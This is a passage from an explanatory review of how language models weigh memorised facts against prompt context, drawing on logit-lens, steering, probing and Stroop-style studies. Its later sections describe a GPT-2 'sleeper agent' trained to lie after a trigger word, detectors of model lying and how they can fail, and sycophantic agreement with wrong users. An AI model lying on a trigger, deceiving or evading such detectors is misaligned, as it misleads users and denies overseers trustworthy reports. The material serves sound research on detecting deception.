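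This doesn't rule out attractors. Most of the movement fit some other landscape, which Quemy has not identified, and between 4% and 45% of the movement that the fitted equations could explain was rotation, which no landscape can produce. Quemy also found that the steps are partly nonlinear, so they are not just a fixed matrix times the vector plus a constant. For individual vectors in the full network, the nonlinear part was typically 17% of the step. Two separate attractors require some nonlinearity, which the accumulator gets from the rule that activity can't fall below zero. These models therefore meet one requirement for competing attractors, but there is no direct evidence that they have them.

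In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) studied how a vector approaches its final state in six models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They recorded the final vector for each of 1,024 passages. As a model processed one passage, they counted its "competitors", the final vectors of other passages that were closer to the current vector than its own final vector was.

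From the first layer Mudarisov and colleagues measured, the vector was closer to its own final state than to the average alternative. Many competitors remained, though their number generally fell in later layers. But when the researchers compared the vectors' directions, they found that some passages that were not competitors at one layer became competitors at the next.

They proved that this can't happen if the vector moves in a straight line toward its final state. The network therefore does more than eliminate candidates one by one from a fixed list. However, these competitors are the final states of unrelated passages, and two of them may predict the same word. The number of competitors also has to reach zero at the last layer, where the vector is its own final state. Mudarisov and colleagues caution that changes in the set of competitors don't establish that the model is searching among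 alternatives.

### When a late reversal is not a reversal

The most striking reversals are in *CoRect*. In 282 of its 500 conflict cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. In 128 of those 282, it stayed first until the last step.

The logit lens can show a reversal like this even when the model's decision does not change, because the lens leaves out anything later layers add on every prompt.

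Suppose Rome's logit is 10 and Paris's is 8 before the last layer, which adds 4 to Paris's logit on every prompt. Paris then wins by 12 to 10. The logit lens shows a sudden reversal, but Rome never had the lead of more than 4 that it needed to win. A tuned lens would have shown Paris ahead by 2 before the last layer.

The final rescaling step can cause a similar illusion. Besides dividing the vector by its size, it multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which can change the ranking of the tokens. For example, if a vector's first entry gives Rome's logit and its second gives Paris's, entries of 3 and 2 put Rome ahead. Learned weights of 0.5 and 1 would then put Paris ahead by 2 to 1.5. *CoRect* describes multiplying each layer's vector by the output matrix without this step. If its last-layer figures do include the rescaling, some of the 128 late reversals could come from that difference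 alone.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens "fundamentally correlational rather than causal", so confirming a reversal requires an intervention. An experimenter could replace the last layer's contribution with its average contribution over unrelated prompts. If Paris still ranks first, the apparent reversal came from something the layer adds on every prompt. If Rome ranks first, the reversal came from what the layer adds for this particular prompt.

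The same concern applies to Chicago's early lead. The tempting cities are the largest in their states or countries, so their names are probably more common in text than the names of the capitals. If later layers treat common and rare words differently on every prompt, that would also change the log-odds. Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with a tuned lens where one was available and report similar results. They present a comparison of how well the two lenses predict human behavior, but not of the early leads.

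### The fit that nobody seems to have tried

No study appears to have fitted an accumulator or a biased-competition model to a transformer's layer-by-layer logits on conflict prompts. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) comes closest, measuring how well intermediate logits track the log-likelihood ratio, the statistically ideal measure of the evidence for one option over another. On one task, the heads in the first layer already added support for an answer, while on another they contributed little and the model relied on further processing in the next layer. This fits the idea that some decisions need more layers, but the tasks involved no conflict between memory and context.

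Fitting the *diffusion decision model*, a standard tool from psychology, to the margin alone can't settle whether there is inhibition. In this model, as *CogFormer* (2026) describes it, noisy evidence accumulates toward one of two boundaries, and its average speed is called the drift. *Node Classification in Networks of Stochastic Evidence Accumulators* (2012) notes that competing leaky accumulators can reduce to the same model.

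The margin equation shows why. It contains w and k only as the difference w − k, so leak and inhibition cancel out when they are equal. With inputs of 1.2 and 1.0, the margin grows by 0.2 per unit of time if k and w are both 0.2, and also if both are zero. The sum of the two activities does distinguish these cases:

d(x1 + x2)/dt = (I1 + I2) − (k + w) × (x1 + x2)

The sum levels off at about 2.2 / 0.4 = 5.5 when both are 0.2, but it keeps growing when both are zero. A fit therefore has to use the logits of both answers.

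It also needs independent measurements of the inputs. Suppose the logit for Paris falls from 8 to 7 in a layer that receives a logit of 10 for Rome. Inhibition of 0.1 per unit of Rome's logit would explain the drop, but so would an input of −1 to Paris with no inhibition. If the inputs can take any value at every layer, a model without inhibition can fit any curve perfectly.

A convincing fit could proceed as follows:

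1. Run prompts that support only Paris or only Rome, and record how much each answer's centered logit gains at every layer.
2. Add a known amount of support for the answer on these prompts and measure how much of it remains after each later layer. The loss gives the leak, k.
3. Run the conflict prompts and estimate w from any remaining shortfall in each answer's logit, using the same values for all prompts.
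4. Predict the logits on new conflict prompts, and compare the errors with those of a model without inhibition and a model with a shared divisor.
5. Add an instruction to follow the text. If biased competition is right, increasing the weight of the context's input should be enough to predict the new logits, without changing k or w.

The values of k and w may have to differ between early, middle and late layers. The experimenter should also repeat the fit with a tuned lens, and leave out the early layers where the two lenses disagree. Otherwise, a change in how the network represents an answer could look like inhibition.

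## What tilts the outcome toward memory or context?

An experimenter can learn what sways a conflict without fitting a model to every layer. It is enough to change one thing in the prompt and count how often each answer wins. In biased competition, the outcome depends on the strength of each source and on the task, which can favor one source over the other. The simplest way to combine them is

margin = a × C − b × M

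where C is the strength of the evidence in the prompt, M is the strength of what the model remembers, and a and b are weights set by the task. With C = 4, M = 3 and both weights at 1, the context answer wins by 1. If an instruction halves a, the memory answer wins by 1.

Neither answer lowers the other in this formula, so it describes independent accumulation with weighted inputs. A result is evidence of inhibition only if the formula can't explain it.

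### How strong each source is

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model first answered from memory, without a document. These answers were right only 40% to 62% of the time, but a wrong memorized answer can also compete with the context.

The models then saw each question again, preceded by a sentence that stated a different answer as fact. In a second version, the model's own answer appeared as its previous turn in a conversation, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model gave the contradicting answer. The last two columns split the second version's results by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

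| Model | Document alone | After own answer | Obscure subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

Every model followed the document less often when its own answer came first, though Gemini barely changed. DeepSeek's large drop is partly due to hedging, since it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.

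The memory answer was now also in the prompt, where the model could copy it, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. But copying alone can't explain the drop either, because when the user's message just introduced the same answer with "You said", GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. The larger drop must come from putting the answer in the model's own turn, announcing a disagreement, or both.

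The effect of popularity is better evidence about memory, because the conversation had the same form for every subject. Each one-unit increase in the log of page views lowered the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Presumably, popular subjects appeared more often in training, so models remember them better. But models may also recognize a false statement more easily when it concerns a familiar subject, which would weaken C instead of strengthening M. Jeripity Venkata picked the false answers at random from answers of the same type, and one named an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

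With the document alone, only Llama's answers clearly depended on popularity. Llama followed the document for 94.7% of obscure subjects and 72.0% of popular ones. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the two situations are different "regimes" governed by different factors, but the formula offers a simpler explanation. Suppose C is 6, and M is 1 for an obscure subject and 3 for a popular one. The context answer wins by 5 for the obscure subject and by 3 for the popular one, so popularity has no visible effect. If stating its own answer first adds 3 to the model's support for that answer, the margins shrink to 2 and 0, and popularity starts to affect the outcome.

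Open models show a similar but less regular pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tended to answer from memory more often. In 17 of their 31 models, memory answers were clearly more common for countries whose names appear often in text. This effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because models trained on 36 trillion tokens remember even rare facts well. Replacing the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the context answer in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19.

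Other influences have little to do with the strength of either source. Rewording the question as a sentence beginning "Of course," shifted Qwen3-14B's rate of memory answers by 95 percentage points, though the abstract gives the largest such shift as 80. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a passage about plant cells before the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93%, while in some Qwen3 and Ministral models the same kind of passage lowered that share by 28 to 39 points. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced memory answers by an average of 13 points in Qwen3 and increased them by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The weights a and b therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a measurement made with one prompt may not hold for another.

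### What an instruction can do

Jeripity Venkata also tested the effect of the task by giving models 100 questions under two different instructions. When told to answer only from the document, every model gave the document's answer essentially every time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%.

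This had the largest effect in the study. Gemini is the clearest case, because its own earlier answer had hardly affected it. It evidently could have answered from memory all along, but defaulted to the document.

The instruction changes the task, but the warning about errors also makes the document weaker evidence. An experimenter could separate these two effects by giving the warning without the instruction. Memory strength still mattered under the instruction, as Llama followed the document for 55.9% of obscure subjects but only 27.3% of popular ones.

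### A direction that selects the source

An instruction passes through many heads and layers before it affects the answer. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a point where the instruction becomes a single signal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with a false statement, an instruction to follow or ignore it, and a question. Each prompt had two versions that differed only in the instruction.

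They then searched for a *direction* in the residual stream, a fixed vector u of length 1, with the following procedure:

1. Run both versions of a prompt and record the vector at the last position after layer 16.
2. Measure how much of each vector lies along u. Replace that amount in one run with the amount from the other, and leave the rest of the vector alone.
3. Adjust u until this replacement makes the model give the answer that the other instruction called for.

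Once they had u, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the amount by hand:

new vector = old vector + (c − current amount) × u

The amount of u was set to c = 6 to make the model follow the context and to c = −6 to make it follow its memory. If the amount starts at −2, for example, setting c to 6 adds 8 × u.

A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the context answer at one setting of the direction and the memory answer at the other. The fine-tuned model got 83% of pairs right this way, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction worked for 73% of pairs in the original model, which did far worse with written instructions, so fine-tuning probably did not create the direction. Minder and colleagues found directions that worked the same way in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

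The signal also seems to come before the answer. Replacing the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 with those produced under the opposite instruction was enough to switch the model's answer. But when the model switched to the context answer, that answer's probability in the intermediate layers stayed low until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers encode which source to use, and that later ones, especially layer 24, use this to load the matching answer.

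This signal resembles the top-down bias in biased competition because the task sets it, it acts before the outcome, and it contains no answer, since the same two values of c work for any question. Unlike that bias, which arrives through feedback, the instruction reaches layer 16 from earlier layers through attention to its words.

A more important difference is that the direction may select a source before the answers compete. In the visual cortex, attention usually reduces the unattended stimulus's influence without removing it. If layer 24 loads only the selected answer, the direction acts more by choosing one answer than by weighting both.

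Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* that the balance between memory and context shifts gradually. They ran questions with and without a contradicting passage, averaged the vectors at one layer in each condition, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding more or less of this direction smoothly changed the shares of memory and context answers in four models, while directions from random splits of the data had no such effect. As they acknowledge, the shares could also change smoothly if the answer to each question flipped abruptly at its own threshold. They also show single questions whose answers become mixed or hesitant between one source and the other. But those answers are many tokens long, so the model could have switched sources while writing. Measuring the logits of both answers at the first token would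 be a better test.

The direction may also do more than settle conflicts. Lou and colleagues report that steering along it improved performance on tasks such as following written rules, where the model only has to use what the prompt provides. Steering on prompts with no rival answer could test whether the direction acts as a bias between competitors. Attention has little effect on a visual neuron's response to a single stimulus, so if the direction works the same way, steering should barely change the only answer's logit.

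### Added support or changed weights?

Attention in the visual cortex seems to multiply the signals from the attended stimulus. An instruction could likewise multiply the signal from one source, or it could add a fixed amount to the margin regardless of how strong the sources are. If telling the model to use its own knowledge raises b, popularity should matter more, because b multiplies M. If the instruction adds a fixed amount, the effect of popularity should stay the same.

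Log-odds are better than percentages for comparing these effects, because percentages can't change much near 0% or 100%. The log-odds here are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of following the document. The table uses Jeripity Venkata's results to show how much lower the log-odds are for popular subjects than for obscure ones. The other three models were too close to 0% or 100% in at least one condition to compare this way.

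| Model | Document alone | After own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Under the instruction, the effect of popularity grew in DeepSeek, as expected from a change in weights, but shrank in Llama. Neither change is reliable, because the last column has only about 33 questions per group.

Lou and colleagues varied the strength of the contextual evidence. With the weakest evidence, steering Llama-3.1-8B toward memory raised the share of memory answers from 33.7% to 56.8%, an increase of 0.95 in log-odds. With the strongest evidence, it raised the share from 17.1% to 47.9%, an increase of 1.5. If the amount of steering was the same both times, the larger increase with the strongest evidence fits a reduction in a, which takes more away from a stronger source. But the result comes from one model on one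 dataset, and steering could have changed other things as well.

*That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies conflicts in code generation, reports that how well steering works depends on the task and on whether the model is being steered toward memory or toward the context. It suggests that a model is easier to steer toward knowledge that appeared often in its training data, and toward the context when it has no strong memory.

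Weighted addition can explain all of these results. Popularity, instructions and steering tilt the outcome, as biased competition also predicts, but their effects don't show that one answer suppresses the other.

### The Stroop task

Psychologists have studied the same combination of strength and control since 1935, when John Ridley Stroop showed people color words printed in ink of a different color. Naming the ink color is hard because people are well practiced at reading. They take about 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a color word and 550 to 650 to name a color. A conflicting word, such as "green" in red ink, delays naming the ink color by about 100 milliseconds, while a matching word speeds it up by 20 to 50. The ink color has almost no effect on reading.

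Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, explained this with a small neural network that has one pathway for words and one for colors. Both pathways lead to the same two responses, "red" and "green". The network trained on words about ten times as often as on colors, so the connections in the word pathway became stronger.

A "task demand" unit for each pathway supplies the control. Each pathway has intermediate units whose activity is

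activity = 1 / (1 + e^−input)

These units have a built-in input of −4, which keeps them almost silent. At that level the curve is nearly flat, so a stimulus has little effect. The task demand unit adds 4 to every unit in the selected pathway, which brings them to the steepest part of the curve. After training, a word adds 2.63 to the unit that represents it and a color adds 2.20. The resulting activities are:

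| Pathway | Selected by the task | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Color | 0.90 | 0.14 |

Some of the word's signal therefore gets through even when the task is to name the color, and the strong connections from the word pathway to the responses magnify it. The color's signal is weaker at both steps, so it hardly affects reading. Like the direction Minder and colleagues found, the task demand unit favors a source without favoring any particular answer.

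Two experiments support the idea that practice matters, not just speed. In one, a color that appeared 400 milliseconds before the word still did not interfere with reading. In the other, people learned to call arbitrary shapes by color names. On the first day, a shape's color interfered with naming the shape, but the shape's name did not interfere with naming the color. After 20 days of practice, the pattern had reversed.

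The Stroop model does not need mutual inhibition. *A PDP Approach to Set Size Effects Within the Stroop Task* (Cohen, Usher and McClelland, 1998), co-written by two of the model's creators, explains that the model used only feed-forward inhibition. The pathway for the word "green" excites the response "green" and inhibits "red", but neither response inhibits the other. Later versions added inhibition between responses, partly because feed-forward inhibition causes problems when there are more than two options. The leaky competing accumulator came out of the same line of work.

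Independent accumulation can reproduce the main effects without even feed-forward inhibition, as long as the response comes when one option leads by a fixed amount. Suppose that a red color adds 3 per unit of time to "red", that the unselected word adds 1 to whichever response it names, and that the required lead is 12:

| Stimulus | Growth of the lead | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Red, no word | 3 | 4 |
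| Red, word "red" | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| Red, word "green" | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 |

A conflicting word slows the response by 2 units of time, while a matching word speeds it up by only 1. People show the same asymmetry. Cohen and colleagues attributed it mainly to the curve that limits each unit's activity, but the threshold is enough to produce it here.

Neither model easily explains every Stroop result. If a single weight controls the word's influence, reducing it should shrink both the interference from a conflicting word and the facilitation from a matching one. *Task conflict in the Stroop task* reports conditions in which interference decreased while facilitation increased.

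### Stroop tests for language models

The closest language-model version gives words temporary new meanings. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) gave 11 model versions prompts that defined "doctor" as "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The definition supports "forest", while the usual meaning supports "hospital". A control prompt instead defined a bland word, such as "class", as "forest".

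The usual meaning interfered in every model, even when the defined answer won easily. In one version of Gemma-2-2B, the defined answer, "forest", led the usual one, "hospital", by 8.0 in log-probability, compared with 16.6 in the control prompts. Counting right and wrong answers would not have shown this interference, because "forest" won in both cases.

As in the 1990 model, stronger habits interfered more. Wang measured how much each model preferred "hospital" to "forest" when the prompt contained no definition. For each additional unit of this preference, interference grew by about 0.11 after controlling for word frequency and other factors. If the usual preference had carried over in full, the increase would have been about 1. The definition therefore seems to remove most, but not all, of the usual meaning's influence, though a noisy measure of preference would also make the slope look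 smaller. In prompts that swapped opposites, such as "small means big", preference and interference were not reliably related.

Wang's patching experiment, which reports the logits of the two answers separately, gives some evidence against inhibition. Wang tested swapped opposites in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In the prompt, Wang defined "small" as "big" and asked for a synonym of "small", so "tiny" competed with "big". Replacing the vectors at three words with those from the matching control prompt restored almost all of the margin "big" had lost to "tiny". The logit of "tiny" fell by 3.1 to 11.1. If "tiny" had been suppressing "big", the logit of "big" should have risen. It changed by between +0.2 and −1.8 in four models and fell by 7.0 in the fifth.

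The raw logits show no sign of an answer recovering from suppression, but a general drop across the vocabulary could hide a rise. The word "small" may also support "big" because the two often appear together, so replacing "small" could remove some of that support.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 54 open models with people on a more traditional version of the Stroop task. Its prompts replaced the ink with a written color label, which the models had to name while ignoring the word.

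| Group | Word matches color | Word conflicts with color | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.1 points |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 5.1 points |

On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters gave the word only 8.9 percentage points more often than people did. Their accuracy dropped 4.3 points more than people's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

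This comparison doesn't show whether the models had weak control or misunderstood the task. A model that always repeats the word would score 100% when the word matches and 0% when it doesn't, so the 55.5% average could come from some models that understood the instruction and others that didn't. The people also saw real ink and had to answer quickly, while the models read text with no time limit.

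Models that accept images can be given the test with colored words. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2-VL-7B named the conflicting ink color correctly in 60.0% of images when the prompt simply asked for it, but in only 31.1% when a longer prompt also included an instruction to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word draws attention to it, which in the formula would strengthen the source the instruction was meant to weaken. But the two prompts differed in other ways, and accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across nine more versions of the prompt.

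They also found that CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, represented words along stronger and more distinct directions than ink colors. Changing its internal vectors along the word directions shifted its choices more reliably than changing them along the color directions. As in the 1990 model, the stronger representation had more influence on the answer.

### Does one conflict prepare a model for the next?

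People usually handle a conflicting Stroop trial better if the previous trial also had a conflict. Psychologists call this *conflict adaptation* and often take it as a sign that people exert more control after a conflict. Conflict adaptation is a stricter test of top-down bias than a single trial, because the instruction stays the same and only the recent history changes.

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 models images of two colored words and asked for both ink colors in order. In the trials of interest, the second word always conflicted with its ink color, while the first did so only in some trials. Twelve of the models gave the correct second color a higher probability when the first word also conflicted with its ink color. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, got every answer right, so the task may have been too easy for it to show the effect.

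Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 of InternVL 3.5 4B that were more active after a conflict. The table shows how often the model got the second word wrong when that word had a conflict.

| First word | Before removing the features | After removing them |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Conflict | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features hardly affected trials in which the second word matched its color, so they seem to help the model name the ink when the word names a different color. But they can't be the only source of adaptation, because even without them, errors were still much rarer after a conflicting first word. Hu describes the features as active in many contexts and hard to interpret, and does not compare removing them with removing random features. Without them, the model also sometimes answered "ink" instead of a color, which suggests that the removal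 impaired more than control.

Hu acknowledges that the adaptation itself may have a simpler cause, since a conflict could make the task clearer. If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink. If the word is "green" in red ink, "red" fits only naming the ink, so the text contains a clearer example of the task when the model names the second color.

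Independent accumulation can explain why a conflicting first word helps, since that example would give the ink extra weight. This explanation requires neither inhibition between the answers nor a mechanism that detects conflict. To test it, an experimenter could begin every prompt with a worked example in which the word and the ink differ. If a conflicting first word then no longer helps, it was probably just clarifying the task.

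## Can signs of internal competition reveal a lie?

When a model lies about a fact it knows, the true answer may still have strong support inside the model even though the model outputs a different one, as can happen with "Paris" in the France prompt.

Researchers who build lie detectors mostly define lying broadly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) says a model lies if it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. "Believes" is used in a practical sense here. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps us predict its behavior.

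### Five cases

Suppose a detector reads the centered logits of the model's answer and of its strongest rival in the later layers, and raises an alarm if the rival's centered logit is above 10. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Answer given | Strongest rival | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie told while the truth is active | 14 | 12 | Yes |
| Honest mistake | 14 | 4 | No |
| Uncertain guess | 6 | 5 | No |
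| Trained lie that never retrieves the truth | 14 | 4 | No |
| Honest answer from a text that contradicts memory | 14 | 12 | Yes |

A model that wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no strong competing answer, so a detector that looks for competition would not flag its mistake. When a model guesses, several answers have weak support. A detector that measured only the gap in support between the top two answers would confuse guesses with lies, because the gap is small in both cases.

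Signs of internal competition can't reveal a lie that training has made automatic. If training rewards a model often enough for saying "Rome" in some situation, the model may learn to say "Rome" there without retrieving the capital of France. Its parameters still store "Paris", and it will give that answer to other prompts, but nothing competes with "Rome" in this one.

The last row shows a false alarm. A model that learned that Argentina are football world champions, and then reads a newer article naming Spain as champions, should answer "Spain". Its memory still supports "Argentina", so the logits look the same as in a lie. Any threshold that flags the lie also flags this honest answer.

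This could make the detector useless in practice, because models often give honest answers that contradict their memory when software adds documents to the prompt. Suppose a model gives 200 such answers and tells 10 lies. If the detector flags 100 of the honest answers and 9 of the lies, only 9 of its 109 alarms are correct, a precision of 8%. Even if it flagged only 10 of the honest answers, more than half of its alarms would be false.

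None of this requires the answers to inhibit each other. Strong mutual inhibition would make lies harder to detect, because it would reduce the true answer's activity to zero before the last layer. The losing tokens in Oskin's comparison kept most of their support, which should help a detector, but they came from ordinary text, not lies.

### *Rift*: a knowing liar and a naive one

The most direct attempt to detect lies by their internal conflict is Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*. A lying model differs from an honest one in two ways: its answer is wrong, and it knows better. To separate the two, Nyoma fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on simple facts and compared three conditions:

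- **Honest answer.** The first copy, a "sleeper agent", gives the right answer when the prompt contains only the question.
- **Knowing lie.** The same copy gives a wrong answer when a trigger word comes before the question.
- **Naive lie.** The second copy trained only on the wrong answers, so it gives them without any trigger.

Nyoma measured conflict by *residual rank*. At each layer, the vectors at all token positions form a matrix, with one row per token. The matrix has a list of singular values, σ1, σ2 and so on, which measure how much of its content lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. Then

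residual rank = 1 − (σ1 + … + σ8) / (σ1 + σ2 + σ3 + …)

A value near zero means eight directions capture nearly everything in the matrix. A higher value means the vectors are more spread out. The table shows averages over all layers, for facts the models had not trained on.

| Model | Honest answer | Knowing lie | Naive lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

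The knowing lie has 2.1 to 2.3 times the residual rank of the naive lie. Since both lies give the same wrong answer, Nyoma concludes that the difference comes from the knowing lie's conflict with what the model knows.

The trigger could also explain the difference, because only the knowing lie has it in the prompt. A matrix can't have more nonzero singular values than it has rows, so a text of eight tokens has a residual rank of zero, and in short texts each extra token can change the residual rank noticeably. Suppose a ten-token text has eight large singular values that add up to 92 and two small ones that add up to 8, giving a residual rank of 0.08. If a trigger adds two tokens and two more singular values of 4 each, the residual rank becomes 16/108, or 0.15. That increase is nearly as large as the difference in the table, even though no lie is involved. Adding the trigger to the naive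 liar's prompts would test this explanation, as would training another copy to give the *right* answer after the trigger.

Nyoma also tested three ordinary chat models without fine-tuning them. Nyoma prompted each model to stay in character in a story where a certain fact was false, and kept only the facts that the model got right when asked plainly and wrong in the story.

| Model | Facts | Honest answer | Lie in the story |
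|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 34 | 0.117 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 0.198 | 0.279 |

For every fact in all three models, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer, so choosing the answer with the higher rank identified the lie every time, without any labels. In Phi-3-mini, even the lie with the lowest residual rank scored above every honest answer and every genuine error. The result was weaker in the smallest model, where errors also had a raised residual rank when Nyoma compared answers to different questions, so the measure partly tracked uncertainty.

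These models might only have been repeating a falsehood they had been given, so Nyoma had two of them play a bluffing game in which they had to invent the lie. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini on 11. Every lie again ranked above the model's truthful answer to the same question, given when it was playing to help a teammate. Telling the models to hide the lie didn't make it harder to detect.

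Story prompts are longer than plain questions, so Nyoma repeated the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 20 facts and padded the honest prompts with the word "Note:" until the lengths matched. Padding raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179, but the lies averaged 0.238 and all 20 still ranked higher. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, but repeating one word probably adds less varied vectors than a story instruction does. A better control would be an equally long story in which staying in character means telling the truth.

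A second length control gave worse results. Nyoma trained a classifier on honest answers and lies from one model family and applied it to another. To put models of different sizes in the same format, it described each vector by its similarity to 48 neutral prompts. The classifier's *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer, averaged 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After padding to control for length, the AUC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the classifier ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Transfer between Qwen and a third family still worked. Padding changes Phi-3's vectors unusually strongly, so it is unclear whether length caused the original success or padding caused the failure.

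### Was the truth competing?

Residual rank measures how spread out the vectors are across the whole text. It doesn't measure how active "Paris" or "Rome" is, and the two answers compete mostly at the last position, which is one row of the matrix. A story about a world with different facts could spread out the vectors without making the true answer any more active.

Another of Nyoma's measures, which comes closer to measuring competition, counts how many different tokens the logit lens ranks first across the upper layers. In GPT-2 small, the count was usually higher for knowing lies, with an AUC of 0.92 against honest answers and 0.97 against naive lies. However, a high count doesn't show that the true answer competed with the lie, because the count doesn't depend on which tokens ranked first. The expected trace of a lie, "Paris" and then "Rome", gives a count of two, while "the", "a", "Rome"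 gives three even though "Paris" never ranks first.

The right answer apparently seldom appeared in the intermediate layers. When Nyoma tried to read it there with the logit lens, he recovered it in only 5% to 15% of cases. That could be a failure of the lens, which is unreliable before the last layers. Newer lenses might do better. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that one of these shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

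If the truth were active and narrowly losing, a small push should also bring it back. Nyoma averaged the difference between the vectors for lies and honest answers, then subtracted this direction while Qwen2.5-1.5B was lying. None of eight lies turned into the truth. Adding the direction to eight honest answers produced only hesitation or incoherent text, not a plausible lie. In GPT-2 small, the sleeper agent often told the truth on new facts despite the trigger even without a push, and a similar push raised the number of true answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20, averaged over three runs.

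*Rift* therefore shows that internal states differ between these small sets of instructed lies and matched honest answers. It gives little reason to think that the difference reflects competition between the lie and the truth.

### Probes for conflict

A more established approach starts from examples of conflict and trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama-3-8B questions with a passage that either agreed with its memorized answer or contradicted it. For the vector x at the last position, their probe computes

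p(conflict) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x))

where training sets the weights w. Separate probes for each layer performed at chance in the early layers, improved from about the eighth, and peaked at about 90% accuracy at the fourteenth.

Another probe predicted which source the model would use. Its performance rose until the sixteenth layer, slightly later than the first probe's. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict before it selects an answer. This order fits biased competition, but a probe shows only when information becomes readable, not when the network uses it.

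The probe could also succeed because passages with false statements read oddly. An experimenter could check this with facts that the model never learned. Equally odd passages about those facts would contradict nothing in its memory, so a probe that detects competition should not respond to them.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) probed models that process images and text, and reports AUCs above 0.93 for some kinds of conflict. As in Llama, the probes' performance peaked in the middle-to-late layers and declined toward the end. *That's Deprecated!* trained probes to tell whether an answer came from memory or context, and found that they transferred between factual questions and code most clearly in larger models.

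These probes detect conflicts that involve no lying but cause false alarms in a lie detector. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses one to make a model more faithful to retrieved documents. When the probe finds a statement in a document that conflicts with the model's memory, software puts special markers around it so that the model gives more weight to the information it needs.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that experiments with contradictory prompts do not separate the source of an answer from the way the model resolved a conflict. A model can copy "Paris" from a passage that agrees with its memory, so an answer can come from the context without any conflict.

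A developer could reduce false alarms by ignoring conflicts in which the model's answer appears in the prompt. But the detector would then miss every case in which a user suggests a wrong answer and the model goes along with it.

### When the user supplies the wrong answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that claim serves as the false sentence in a conflict prompt. The model may agree because it can't detect the error, or despite detecting it.

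*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used the logit lens and activation patching to look for the second possibility. According to Pandey's summary in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), it found a late-layer override in seven models of about 7 billion parameters.

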